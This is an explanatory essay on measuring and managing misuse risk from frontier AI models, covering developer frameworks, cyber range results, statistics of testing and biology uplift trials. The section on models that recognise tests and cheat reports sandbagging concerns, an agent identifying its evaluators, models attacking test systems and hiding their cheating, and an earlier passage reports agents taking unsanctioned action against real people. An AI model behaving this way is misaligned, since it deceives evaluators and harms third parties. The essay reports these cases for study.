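- Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on a misuse ÷ average effect on a use)

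If the product is above 1, the harm the restriction prevents outweighs the value it destroys. Suppose there are 10 misuses for every 10,000 legitimate uses, and the average misuse does 500 times as much harm as the average legitimate use does good. The value ratio is then 0.5. Anderljung and Hazell cite an early OpenAI classifier for AI-written text that caught 26% of such text and wrongly flagged 9% of other text. A misuse filter that had the same rates and blocked everything it flagged would have a targetedness ratio of about 2.9. The product is about 1.4, so the filter would be worth having.

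But if half of the blocked attackers got the same answer from another model, the average effect on a misuse would be halved and the product would fall to 0.7, so the filter would do more harm than good. The result also depends heavily on the estimate of average harm. For a model that could help cause a pandemic, that estimate is largely a guess about one extremely rare event, and a different guess could justify almost any restriction or none.

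### Turning a tolerable risk into a threshold

NIST sets out seven objectives for developers: identify potential misuse, plan how to manage it, protect the model from theft where necessary, measure the risk, reduce it before release, monitor and respond to misuse afterwards, and disclose how they do all this. NIST says developers can start with cheap tests to rule a danger out, and run more realistic tests only if the results are worrying or unclear. It also suggests a margin of safety, because attackers will keep finding new ways to use a model after its release. The margin should be larger when the possible harm is more severe or the estimate less certain.

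NIST's guidelines for managing the misuse risk of dual-use foundation models are voluntary. The agency published the second draft in January 2025, days before President Trump revoked the executive order it was partly based on. The announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, invited comments until 15 March 2025 but gave no date for a final version.

An earlier draft had proposed that developers estimate the risk from a model and compare it with the most risk they would accept. Schuett, Williams and colleagues, in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, their comments on that draft, objected that risk estimates are still too unreliable to base release decisions on. They distinguish a risk threshold, a limit on the probability and severity of harm, from a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer must have adequate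 safeguards. Risk thresholds are more principled, because harm is what people care about, but testers can check capability thresholds more reliably. Schuett and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds.

In the water example, suppose a government will tolerate no more than two successful attacks a year. With 1,000 attempts a year, the overall chance of success must not exceed 0.2%. If the model only affects the crossing, the chance of success at that step can rise from 2% to no more than 4%. The developer might set its capability threshold at 3%, leaving a margin for attackers who use the model more skilfully than the testers did. It can then compare the results of a trial with that threshold.

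The number still depends on the estimate of attempts. If 3,000 people tried rather than 1,000, and amateurs using the model succeeded at the crossing just under 3% of the time, there would be more than four attacks a year. A capability threshold doesn't remove this uncertainty, but it lets people argue about the number of attackers when they set the threshold rather than just before a release, when the developer has a product to sell.

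### What OpenAI, Anthropic and the EU code require

OpenAI's framework covers severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks a category of capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to achieve in the same way with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The current categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

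In each category, OpenAI sets a High threshold for models that significantly increase an existing danger and a Critical threshold for models that could create a new kind of danger. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI may not release a High model until it has put adequate safeguards in place. A Critical model requires safeguards even during development, and the framework commits OpenAI to halt development until it has specified what those safeguards must be. An internal group advises on these decisions, the company's leaders make them, and a committee of the board oversees them.

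Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, drops that general commitment, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The policy still describes dangerous levels of capability, but it separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits Anthropic to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks from its models. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop alone, less careful ones will set the pace.

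This is an argument from marginal risk, and OpenAI's framework allows a similar one. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided it announces the change and still protects its own model better than the competitor does. The reasoning is sound when the competitor's model is a good substitute. But every developer could use it at the same time, each citing the others as the reason its own restraint would achieve nothing.

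Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to show that they meet their legal duties for the most capable models. Signatories must assess the risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from cyberattacks, from harmful manipulation, and from loss of control over AI. For each risk, a company must set tiers based on measurable capabilities, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. It must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, allowing for a margin of safety, and may not go ahead if it isn't. Because each company largely chooses its own thresholds for these tiers, two companies could place the same model in different tiers without either breaking the code.

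### When a model reaches the threshold

Where a threshold falls depends heavily on its wording. OpenAI doesn't say how much assistance is "meaningful", and it counts a model as Critical in cybersecurity if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many" well-protected systems without human intervention. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical forum post about the 2025 version, concludes that the framework isn't much of a commitment. Its author was moderately worried about the thresholds, especially in cybersecurity, and pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

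Even impressive results can be hard to match to such wording. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. That is surely "many" flaws, but they are all in one piece of software, and "helped" does not specify how much the researchers did themselves. OpenAI rated the model Critical anyway, which suggests it was not using the vague wording to avoid the label. Some vagueness may also be honest. Schuett and colleagues think official guidance should leave room for doubt about which models are dangerous, because nobody knows exactly. A developer could deal with much of the problem by publishing the test results that it would treat as crossing each general threshold.

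A precise threshold does not help with a threat that the framework omits. The phishing campaign that Microsoft described would fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, as would most fraud. In 2025 OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework, saying it would address the risk through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Those measures may be adequate, but under the framework no measured level of persuasive ability would oblige OpenAI to delay a release. The EU code covers harmful manipulation and asks signatories to set such a level. NIST asks developers to record how they chose their threat profiles and why they consider the list adequate, so that outsiders can at least look for gaps.

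OpenAI's Critical threshold faced its first real test in August 2026, when the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. Eleven days later, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, said that Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face had made it more urgent to strengthen safeguards throughout training. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached Critical and said OpenAI had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber activity.

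None of this necessarily broke the framework, which required a halt only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. Critical was never a "red line" as Schuett and colleagues use the term, meaning a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. But the 2025 framework had not defined the safeguards for Critical models, so OpenAI was working out what would be adequate while it prepared one for sale, and outsiders had no earlier standard to hold it to.

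OpenAI replies in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it has become stricter. It says a model must now pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases, and says it has paused internal training and held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its standards. Holding back a finished product costs money, so this is better evidence of restraint than a promise.

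A developer can also have good reasons to move a threshold. If water companies halved attackers' chances of success, the expected number of attacks would reach two a year when amateurs using a model succeeded at the crossing 8% of the time, rather than 4%. The developer could reasonably raise its threshold once somebody had measured the improvement. It could also publish that rule in advance, when it has no model near the threshold and little to gain from changing it.

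## Testing what a model can do

A threshold is useful only if testers can tell whether a model has crossed it. For the hypothetical attack on a water company, that means measuring how often an attacker with the model's help gets from the office network to the network that controls the pumps. The most direct method is a trial in which people attempt the task, but trials are slow and need many volunteers. Testers therefore usually start by measuring how far the model gets on the task by itself.

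### Questions, tasks and simulated networks

The easiest way to test a model is to ask it hundreds of questions and score the answers automatically, which testers can repeat for every new release. A score means little without a comparison, so AISI also gave its chemistry and biology questions to people with doctorates or equivalent professional experience. They scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. According to AISI, leading models have since far surpassed them in biology and are catching up fast in chemistry. But someone who can answer questions about an experiment may still be unable to carry it out, so AISI also has models write laboratory protocols and work out why an experiment failed.

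Tasks with a checkable result come closer to an attacker's work. In a capture-the-flag task, the model must break into a small test system and retrieve a hidden string of letters and numbers, called the flag. A computer can check the flag, so nobody has to judge the attempt. AISI sorts these tasks into four levels of difficulty, and reported that models progressed from apprentice-level tasks in 2023 to expert-level tasks in 2025. Expert-level tasks typically require more than ten years' experience. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that by April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

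Each of these tasks mainly tests one skill. A real attack may involve dozens of steps across several computers, and a model that can manage each step separately may still lose track of a long plan. So AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. Ranges are the most realistic of these tests, but they take far more work to build and run, so there are few of them (AISI had two in May 2026).

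### Getting the model's best performance

Testers have to decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. With safeguards on, the model may refuse to attack the network, so a low score could reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability. AISI normally tests with the provider's cyber classifiers off and internet access allowed, to measure the most the model can do. The result applies to someone who has stolen the weights or found a way round the safeguards. It overstates what an ordinary customer can get the model to do, so developers also need to test how well the safeguards work.

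This set-up makes the test itself more dangerous. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It has since tightened the security of its tests.

Testers also have to bring out the model's full ability, a task known as elicitation. They write clear instructions, connect the model to suitable tools, let it try more than once, and build a scaffold, the software that feeds results back to the model and keeps it working towards its goal. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write data beyond the memory reserved for it. Researchers at another project, Naptime, then gave the same model a better scaffold, and it exploited 71%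 at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. The first result had greatly understated the ability of a model that was already in use.

### AISI's network range

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a small company's network. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A model can use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) per attempt.

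In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Model | The Last Ones | 95% interval for its success rate | Cooling Tower |
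|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | Not finished |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | Not finished |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | 3 of 10 |

Cooling Tower, the other range, includes operational technology, the equipment that runs pumps and other machinery. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office systems before it reached the machinery, so its failure did not show whether it could have attacked the machinery. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes the same difficulty for GPT-5.5. A developer worried about water companies would have learned little from these failures, but should be concerned about the later checkpoint's three successes.

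Both ranges are easier than many real networks. They have no active defenders, lack common security tools, and do not penalize a model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access. More recently, the security company Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the model scored 52% on evasion, barely above the 51% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Evasion probably matters most on a monitored network, so gains on undefended ranges may overstate the gains against a careful defender.

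### What ten attempts can establish

If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, its estimated success rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate just under 7% would succeed three or more times in ten only about 2.5% of the time, and one with a true rate just over 65% would succeed three or fewer times about as rarely. Ten attempts are therefore too few to tell whether the model nearly always fails or usually succeeds.

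The later checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the earlier one in 3 of 10, which is weak evidence that the later checkpoint was better. The intervals overlap a good deal, and if chance alone had distributed the nine successes, a split at least as uneven as six to three would occur about 37% of the time. The later checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, is more persuasive.

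Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its attempts. A model that succeeds 26% of the time would also fail ten times in a row in about one of every twenty such tests, so ten failures alone cannot exclude a rate close to the 30% observed for Mythos Preview. The average number of steps completed is more informative, because every attempt contributes to it even when none reaches the end. Low thresholds are especially hard to check by counting failures. To be 95% confident that a model's success rate is below 3%, the threshold in the water example, testers would need 99 failures in a row, which would use almost ten billion tokens at 100 million per attempt.

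Attackers, however, may need only one success. An attacker who succeeds 30% of the time and makes ten independent attempts has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, because the chance that all ten fail is 0.7^10, or about 3%. Even at a 7% success rate, the bottom of the interval, the chance of at least one success is about one half. A developer that reported only whether its model usually succeeds would miss this risk.

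This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose the model always succeeds against three in ten networks and never against the others. Ten attempts on one company would still have only a 30% chance of success, while ten attempts on randomly chosen companies would have a 97% chance of getting into at least one. An alert defender also makes later attempts harder by closing whatever gap the first one exposed. The 97% figure is therefore more relevant to criminals who will take any victim than to a spy who wants one particular company.

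### Time horizons

A range is a poor way to track progress over several years, because old models score zero and new ones may soon finish every time. AISI therefore also estimates time horizons, which measure how long a task a model can complete, based on the time a human expert would need. Testers run the model on many tasks of different lengths and fit a curve to its success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 80%, which AISI estimated at 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

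In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon on its cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Leaving out any single model gave an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, though AISI could not tell whether they marked a lasting acceleration.

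Other researchers have found similar rates. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks from the results of METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. Lyptus Research, which worked with ten security professionals, estimated 5.7 months for cyber tasks since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The trend is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to AISI's tasks. But all three groups use much the same method, so a flaw in it could affect all their estimates. In particular, a horizon of two hours does not mean that a model can do everything an expert does in two hours, because models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, yet easily complete others that people find hard.

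The human times are also uncertain. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and AISI has few timings for those six.

By the spring of 2026, those six tasks had become too easy. Mythos Preview completed all of them at every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same for five. A test is saturated when a model passes nearly everything. It still shows the minimum the model can do, but it can't distinguish a slightly better model from a far better one. AISI is making its ranges harder by adding active defences. Testers need to build harder tests while models still fail parts of the old ones, or they will be unable to measure progress for a time.

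### How a token budget changes the result

AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it calculated these horizons, so that it could compare old and new models on equal terms. It acknowledged that the limit understated what the models could do. Later in 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that the best models had a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. At one doubling every 4.7 months, that sevenfold difference corresponds to about 13 months of progress. A defender who planned around the lower figure might expect to have a year to prepare for capabilities that models already had.

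AISI also found that, for models released over the previous year, progress was about 60% steeper with the larger budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. A small budget therefore hides more of a model's ability with each generation. AISI notes that extra budget rarely changed results until recently, since older models got stuck early and made little use of more tokens. Testers who set their limits in those years had good reason to think they were generous.

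A token limit affects results most on long tasks. According to AISI, a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. No model finished The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens. If AISI had given Mythos Preview ten attempts at 10 million tokens each, it would presumably have recorded ten failures and might have concluded that the success rate was at most 26%. That bound would have been misleading, because it accounts for chance but not for a token limit that is too low.

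McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026) looked for the same effect in other subjects. They gave models much larger token budgets than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on difficult mathematics problems and on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. They rose by less than one point on a medical test and on software engineering tasks whose usual budget was already large. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens.

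On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when it wasn't. A cyber test without feedback or a second attempt is therefore likely to understate the danger, because real attackers usually find out at once whether an attack has worked. Extra tokens would probably help less with growing a pathogen, where it may take days to learn that a step has failed, although neither AISI nor McFadyen and colleagues tested that case.

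Evaluators can avoid a misleading budget by reporting a curve of how success changes as the budget grows, and by raising the budget until the curve goes flat. McFadyen and colleagues point out that both ends of the curve are useful. The low-budget end shows what a poorly funded attacker could do, and the high-budget end shows what a well-resourced one could do. If the threat profile names the attacker, evaluators can tell which part of the curve is relevant. For the amateur who wants to stop the pumps, a success that takes 100 million tokens may not matter yet, but it will if the price of tokens keeps falling.

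### Why the highest danger detected is a minimum

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, describe imperfect tests mathematically. They place every danger on a single scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in their examples. Nobody can observe an AI model's true level on this scale, so testers run tests at many levels, and their estimate is the highest level at which any test has detected an ability. A test never detects an ability the model lacks, but it may miss one the model has, because the testers chose a poor prompt or stopped too soon.

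Suppose a model is at level 8, and testers have one test each for levels 6, 7 and 8. Each test detects an ability the model has 70% of the time, independently of the others, and the testers' estimate is the highest level detected. The estimate has a 70% chance of being 8, a 21% chance of being 7 (when the level 8 test misses and the level 7 test doesn't), and about a 6% chance of being 6. All three tests miss about 3% of the time. The estimate can be correct or too low but never too high, so its average is below the true level.

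Bova and colleagues replace the separate tests with a detection rate, r, which describes how thoroughly testers cover each level. If the true level is Y, the probability that the estimate comes out no higher than some lower level y is:

P(estimate ≤ y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to Y

The integral adds up all the testing between y and Y. More testing in that range makes it less likely that every test there has missed. If the detection rate is a constant, k, and the true level is well above zero, the estimate is too low by about 1/k on average. That is half a level for a rate of 2 and two levels for a rate of 0.5.

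The formula also gives the chance of missing a threshold. If the threshold is at level 5, the model has reached level 10, and the detection rate is 0.5 at every level, the chance that no test has detected anything above the threshold is exp(−0.5 × 5), or about 8%. If the testers lacked the resources to build hard tests, so that the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, the chance rises to exp(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)), or about 41%. Bova and colleagues report the same rise, from just under 10% to 40%. When they put the threshold in the range with few tests, the chance of missing it exceeded 80%.

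If testers built only very hard tests, they would see little of a model's progress until it was already dangerous, and would take longer to detect that it had crossed the threshold. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the effort between tests just above the current estimate of the model's danger and tests for much more severe dangers.

The numbers in this exercise are invented, and a single scale cannot really measure both hacking and biology. The most optimistic assumption is probably that the tests are independent. If every test has the same small token budget, they may all miss a dangerous capability for the same reason, and adding more such tests will not help. Bova and colleagues also describe a failure that no test design can prevent, in which a company close to a deadline dismisses the first warning as a false alarm and puts its remaining effort into justifying the dismissal.

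### Models that recognise tests, and models that cheat

A model could also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart worry that a model might recognise a test of its hacking ability, perform poorly, and so lead its developer to adopt weaker security than necessary. To underperform only on tests, the model would have to detect them, which is plausible. AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running software, and took precautions to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The experiment did not show that an agent would change its behaviour because of such clues.

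Testers can remove names and other clues from the environment and make the task look like ordinary work. They can also fine-tune the model on examples of the ability they suspect it of hiding, since training that rewards success should make it harder for the model to keep failing on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart think this may work for known kinds of software flaw, where people can supply the examples. They don't think it can work for abilities no human has, because nobody could write the examples.

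The opposite problem is better documented. AISI defines cheating as breaking a task's rules or going outside its scope to reach the goal. Every model examined in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) tried to cheat in some attempts. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others attacked the system running the test. In one case, a setup error by AISI made the task impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems, which set off a security alert.

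A model that cheats by looking up the flag gets credit for an attack it never carried out. This breaks the assumption that prevents overestimates in Bova and colleagues' model. Cheating may also reveal a danger the test wasn't designed to measure, since a model that can break into the testing system evidently has some skill at hacking.

Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. Models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often wrote nothing about it in their reasoning. AISI has a second AI model search the full record of each attempt, and people review the records before AISI publishes a capability result. CAISI has built a similar search tool. AISI believes that no cheating has gone undetected in its published results, but acknowledges limits to that assurance. Cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The checks also take time, and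 AISI fears that shorter release schedules will leave outside testers unable to verify their results.

Reading the records can also correct scores that are too low. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 of them and found attempts in which the model had refused the task or its tools had malfunctioned. Testers who treat those failures as evidence of inability will underestimate what the model can do.

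### Whether tests can show that a model is safe

Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests of behaviour can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. A model that completes an attack has the ability to do so, but one that fails might still succeed with a better scaffold, more training or a method nobody has thought of. Testers have no principled way to tell when they have reached the limit of a model's ability. They may also overlook a threat altogether. For instance, a language model also trained on genetic data might find biological dangers that no expert would think to ask about.

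They are equally doubtful about forecasts. Developers hope a milder ability will appear before the dangerous one, giving them time to react. Barnett and Thiergart object that the gap may be shorter than the interval between tests, or that both abilities may arrive together. AISI's results for Mythos Preview illustrate the concern. The first checkpoint failed to get through the office part of Cooling Tower, but a later one finished the whole range three times. AISI published the two results a month apart.

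Barnett and Thiergart still grant that tests are useful for more than establishing a minimum for what a model can do. Tests also improve the scientific understanding of AI, give society early warning of jobs that models may soon do and crimes they may assist, and provide shared facts for arguments about regulation. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle assess the risk of misuse, because testers need only find what human attackers could get out of the model. They think the risk from a misaligned model acting on its own is much harder to test, because the model might use abilities that no human had managed to elicit.

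One can also object that they ask for more certainty than a decision requires. Two years before Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. It was reasonable then to conclude that they could not take over a company's network, even though nobody had proved it. In November 2024, AISI published a template for arguing that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. Such an argument is convincing when a model fails at tasks much easier than the dangerous one. The strongest models no longer fail at these easier cyber tasks, so their developers have to rely on safeguards and restricted access instead.

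For misuse, the argument depends on whether testers can do better than attackers. Barnett and Thiergart think testers could outperform amateurs, though perhaps not governments, and in 2024 they doubted that existing tests were thorough enough. While a model remains closed, testers have the advantage of being able to use a version that never refuses and train it specifically for the dangerous task. If somebody steals or publishes the weights, attackers can do the same, and they can keep trying for years after the testers have moved on to newer models.

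## Measuring how much a model helps a person

Tests of a model alone don't measure how well a person can use it. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5 scored 56% on a set of virology questions, against 22% for experts. But someone who has never worked in a laboratory may not know what to ask, or notice when an answer is wrong. An uplift trial measures how much a model helps such a person. Researchers divide volunteers into two groups, give both the same task, and let only one group use the model. Because the groups were assigned at random, a large enough difference in their results is probably due to the model.

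### How researchers design an uplift trial

The volunteers should resemble the attacker in the threat profile. Experts may not need the model's help, and complete beginners may fail with or without it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Amazon that set a minimum and a maximum level of knowledge for participants. For biology, they needed at least one relevant college course but could not have a degree in the subject.

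People in the control group, who don't have the model, can usually search the internet, since an attacker could do that anyway. Keeping them from using AI is difficult. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, warns that search engines now include AI features, and that participants may consult a chatbot at home or swap tips with someone in the other group. Any of these would help the control group and make the model look less useful than it is. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that a company may update the model partway through the study, which makes it unclear exactly which version the result describes.

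Researchers also have to define success before they start. They can ask participants for a written plan and have experts mark it, which takes hours or days and can cover a whole attack. But someone who writes a good plan may not be able to carry it out. Laboratory work gives firmer results, because researchers can check the product with instruments, but participants need weeks to make mistakes and try again.

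Researchers cannot let volunteers practise on a dangerous pathogen, so laboratory trials use harmless materials that require similar skills. Making the task more harmless also makes it less certain that success would carry over to the real one.

### Four people against five

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks used harmless materials, and no task used the product of another, so nobody carried out the whole process.

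Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group. One group of 76 people had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 people could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group they came from. Four people in the internet group later admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

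The main measure was completion of three core tasks. Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed them (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with models (5.2%). Two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the model group's success rate to the internet-only group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

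Hong and colleagues had expected a much easier job. Their pilot work suggested success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and at those rates 75 people per group would have been enough. The number required depends on the rates in each group, p₁ and p₂:

n per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The constant 7.85 corresponds to a two-sided test with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, meaning the trial would detect a real effect of that size four times in five. For a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, the bracketed term is 0.176 and the squared difference is 0.00436, which gives about 320 people per group.

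| Success without the model | Success with the model | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8% | 40.4% | About 70 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | About 320 |
| 6.6% | 9.2% | About 1,700 |
| 2% | 6% | About 370 |
| 2% | 3% | About 3,800 |

The trial used a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement and would require about 250 people per group. Following *Principles and Guidelines*, which calls for a 0.5% false-alarm risk for new claims, would require about 540 per group. Even with 320 people per group, participants would spend up to 100,000 hours in the laboratory in total.

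The last two rows of the table apply to the water company's pumps, where an amateur without a model has a 2% chance of crossing to the control network. A developer with a threshold of 3% would need almost 8,000 volunteers to tell whether its model had raised the chance that far. Small trials can detect a model that greatly improves what amateurs can do, but they are nearly useless for checking a threshold close to a low starting rate. For that, a developer would have to rely on tests of the model alone, or measure something that happens more often than complete success.

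### Partial progress

Hong and colleagues also had data on more common outcomes. In the cell culture task, 69% of the model group succeeded, against 55% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates just missed the trial's standard for statistical significance, but met it among people who attended nearly every session (80% against 63%). The researchers also divided four tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

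They then combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model, which estimated that people with AI help were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This makes some benefit likely and a tripling unlikely. But the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and it assumes that the tasks are similar enough for results on one to help estimate the effect on another. The same analysis estimated that people with AI help were only 1.32 times as likely to complete the core sequence, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. That is well below the near-tripling you would get by cubing 1.4.

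Records of participants' activity help explain the modest benefit. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often made errors in a task that required analysing genetic sequences. Two-fifths of the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense for manual skills that are easier to show than to describe. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to see them as less useful, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

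*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a small pilot study, concludes that uplift studies should aim to describe how people use a model and that seeking statistical power makes no sense. Its reason is that regulators are not yet using these studies to make yes-or-no decisions. But AI companies do make such decisions, because their own frameworks tie safeguards to thresholds. A description of how people use a model can show a developer which kinds of help to block, but it cannot establish whether the model has crossed a threshold.

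### Trials with newer models

Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026. Newer evidence comes mostly from written plans, which are quicker to collect.

In the Amazon trial, 527 participants planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks in invented scenarios. Some used only the internet, some used an unreleased model from the start, and others made a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts marked the plans without knowing who had used the model. Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the marking scale, and appeared both in plans made with the model from the start and in revised plans. Only the improvement in radiological plans met this standard. Amazon retrained the model and updated its filters, and reports that the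 new version no longer exceeded the thresholds.

The results also show why a control group is necessary. Experts judged the model's instructions to be expert quality in 69% of the chemical cases, but the chemical plans did not improve enough to count as material uplift. Without a control group that had only the internet, the 69% would have looked like proof of danger. The rule that both kinds of plan must improve is lenient for a safety test, because a model that helps people revise a plan but not start one is still helping them. The chemical results showed some sign of this.

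Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, from April 2026, reports a smaller trial with more qualified people. Biologists with doctorates had up to 16 hours to write a laboratory procedure for a difficult virus, and markers looked for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people with Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for the ten people with an earlier model, Opus 4.6. Anthropic says the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the control group, which had only six members. But in an earlier trial, ten people with the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group. This could be because the conditions differed, as Anthropic acknowledges, or because groups of ten are too small to rank the models.

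In five attempts on its own, Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 errors, about the same as the biologists who used it. If larger samples show the same result, a trained person adds little to the written part of the work, and a test of the model alone could replace this kind of trial. The steps after the writing would still need people. Anthropic stresses that there is a large gap between having even a perfect procedure and carrying it out.

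To test Mythos 5, released in June, Anthropic paired each of six biologists with someone skilled at using AI and asked the teams to protect crops against an invented disease. Two of the three teams with a generalist biologist beat all three teams with a specialist in plant disease. Graders thought the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours. In another exercise, five teams of non-experts planned a biological catastrophe. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps.

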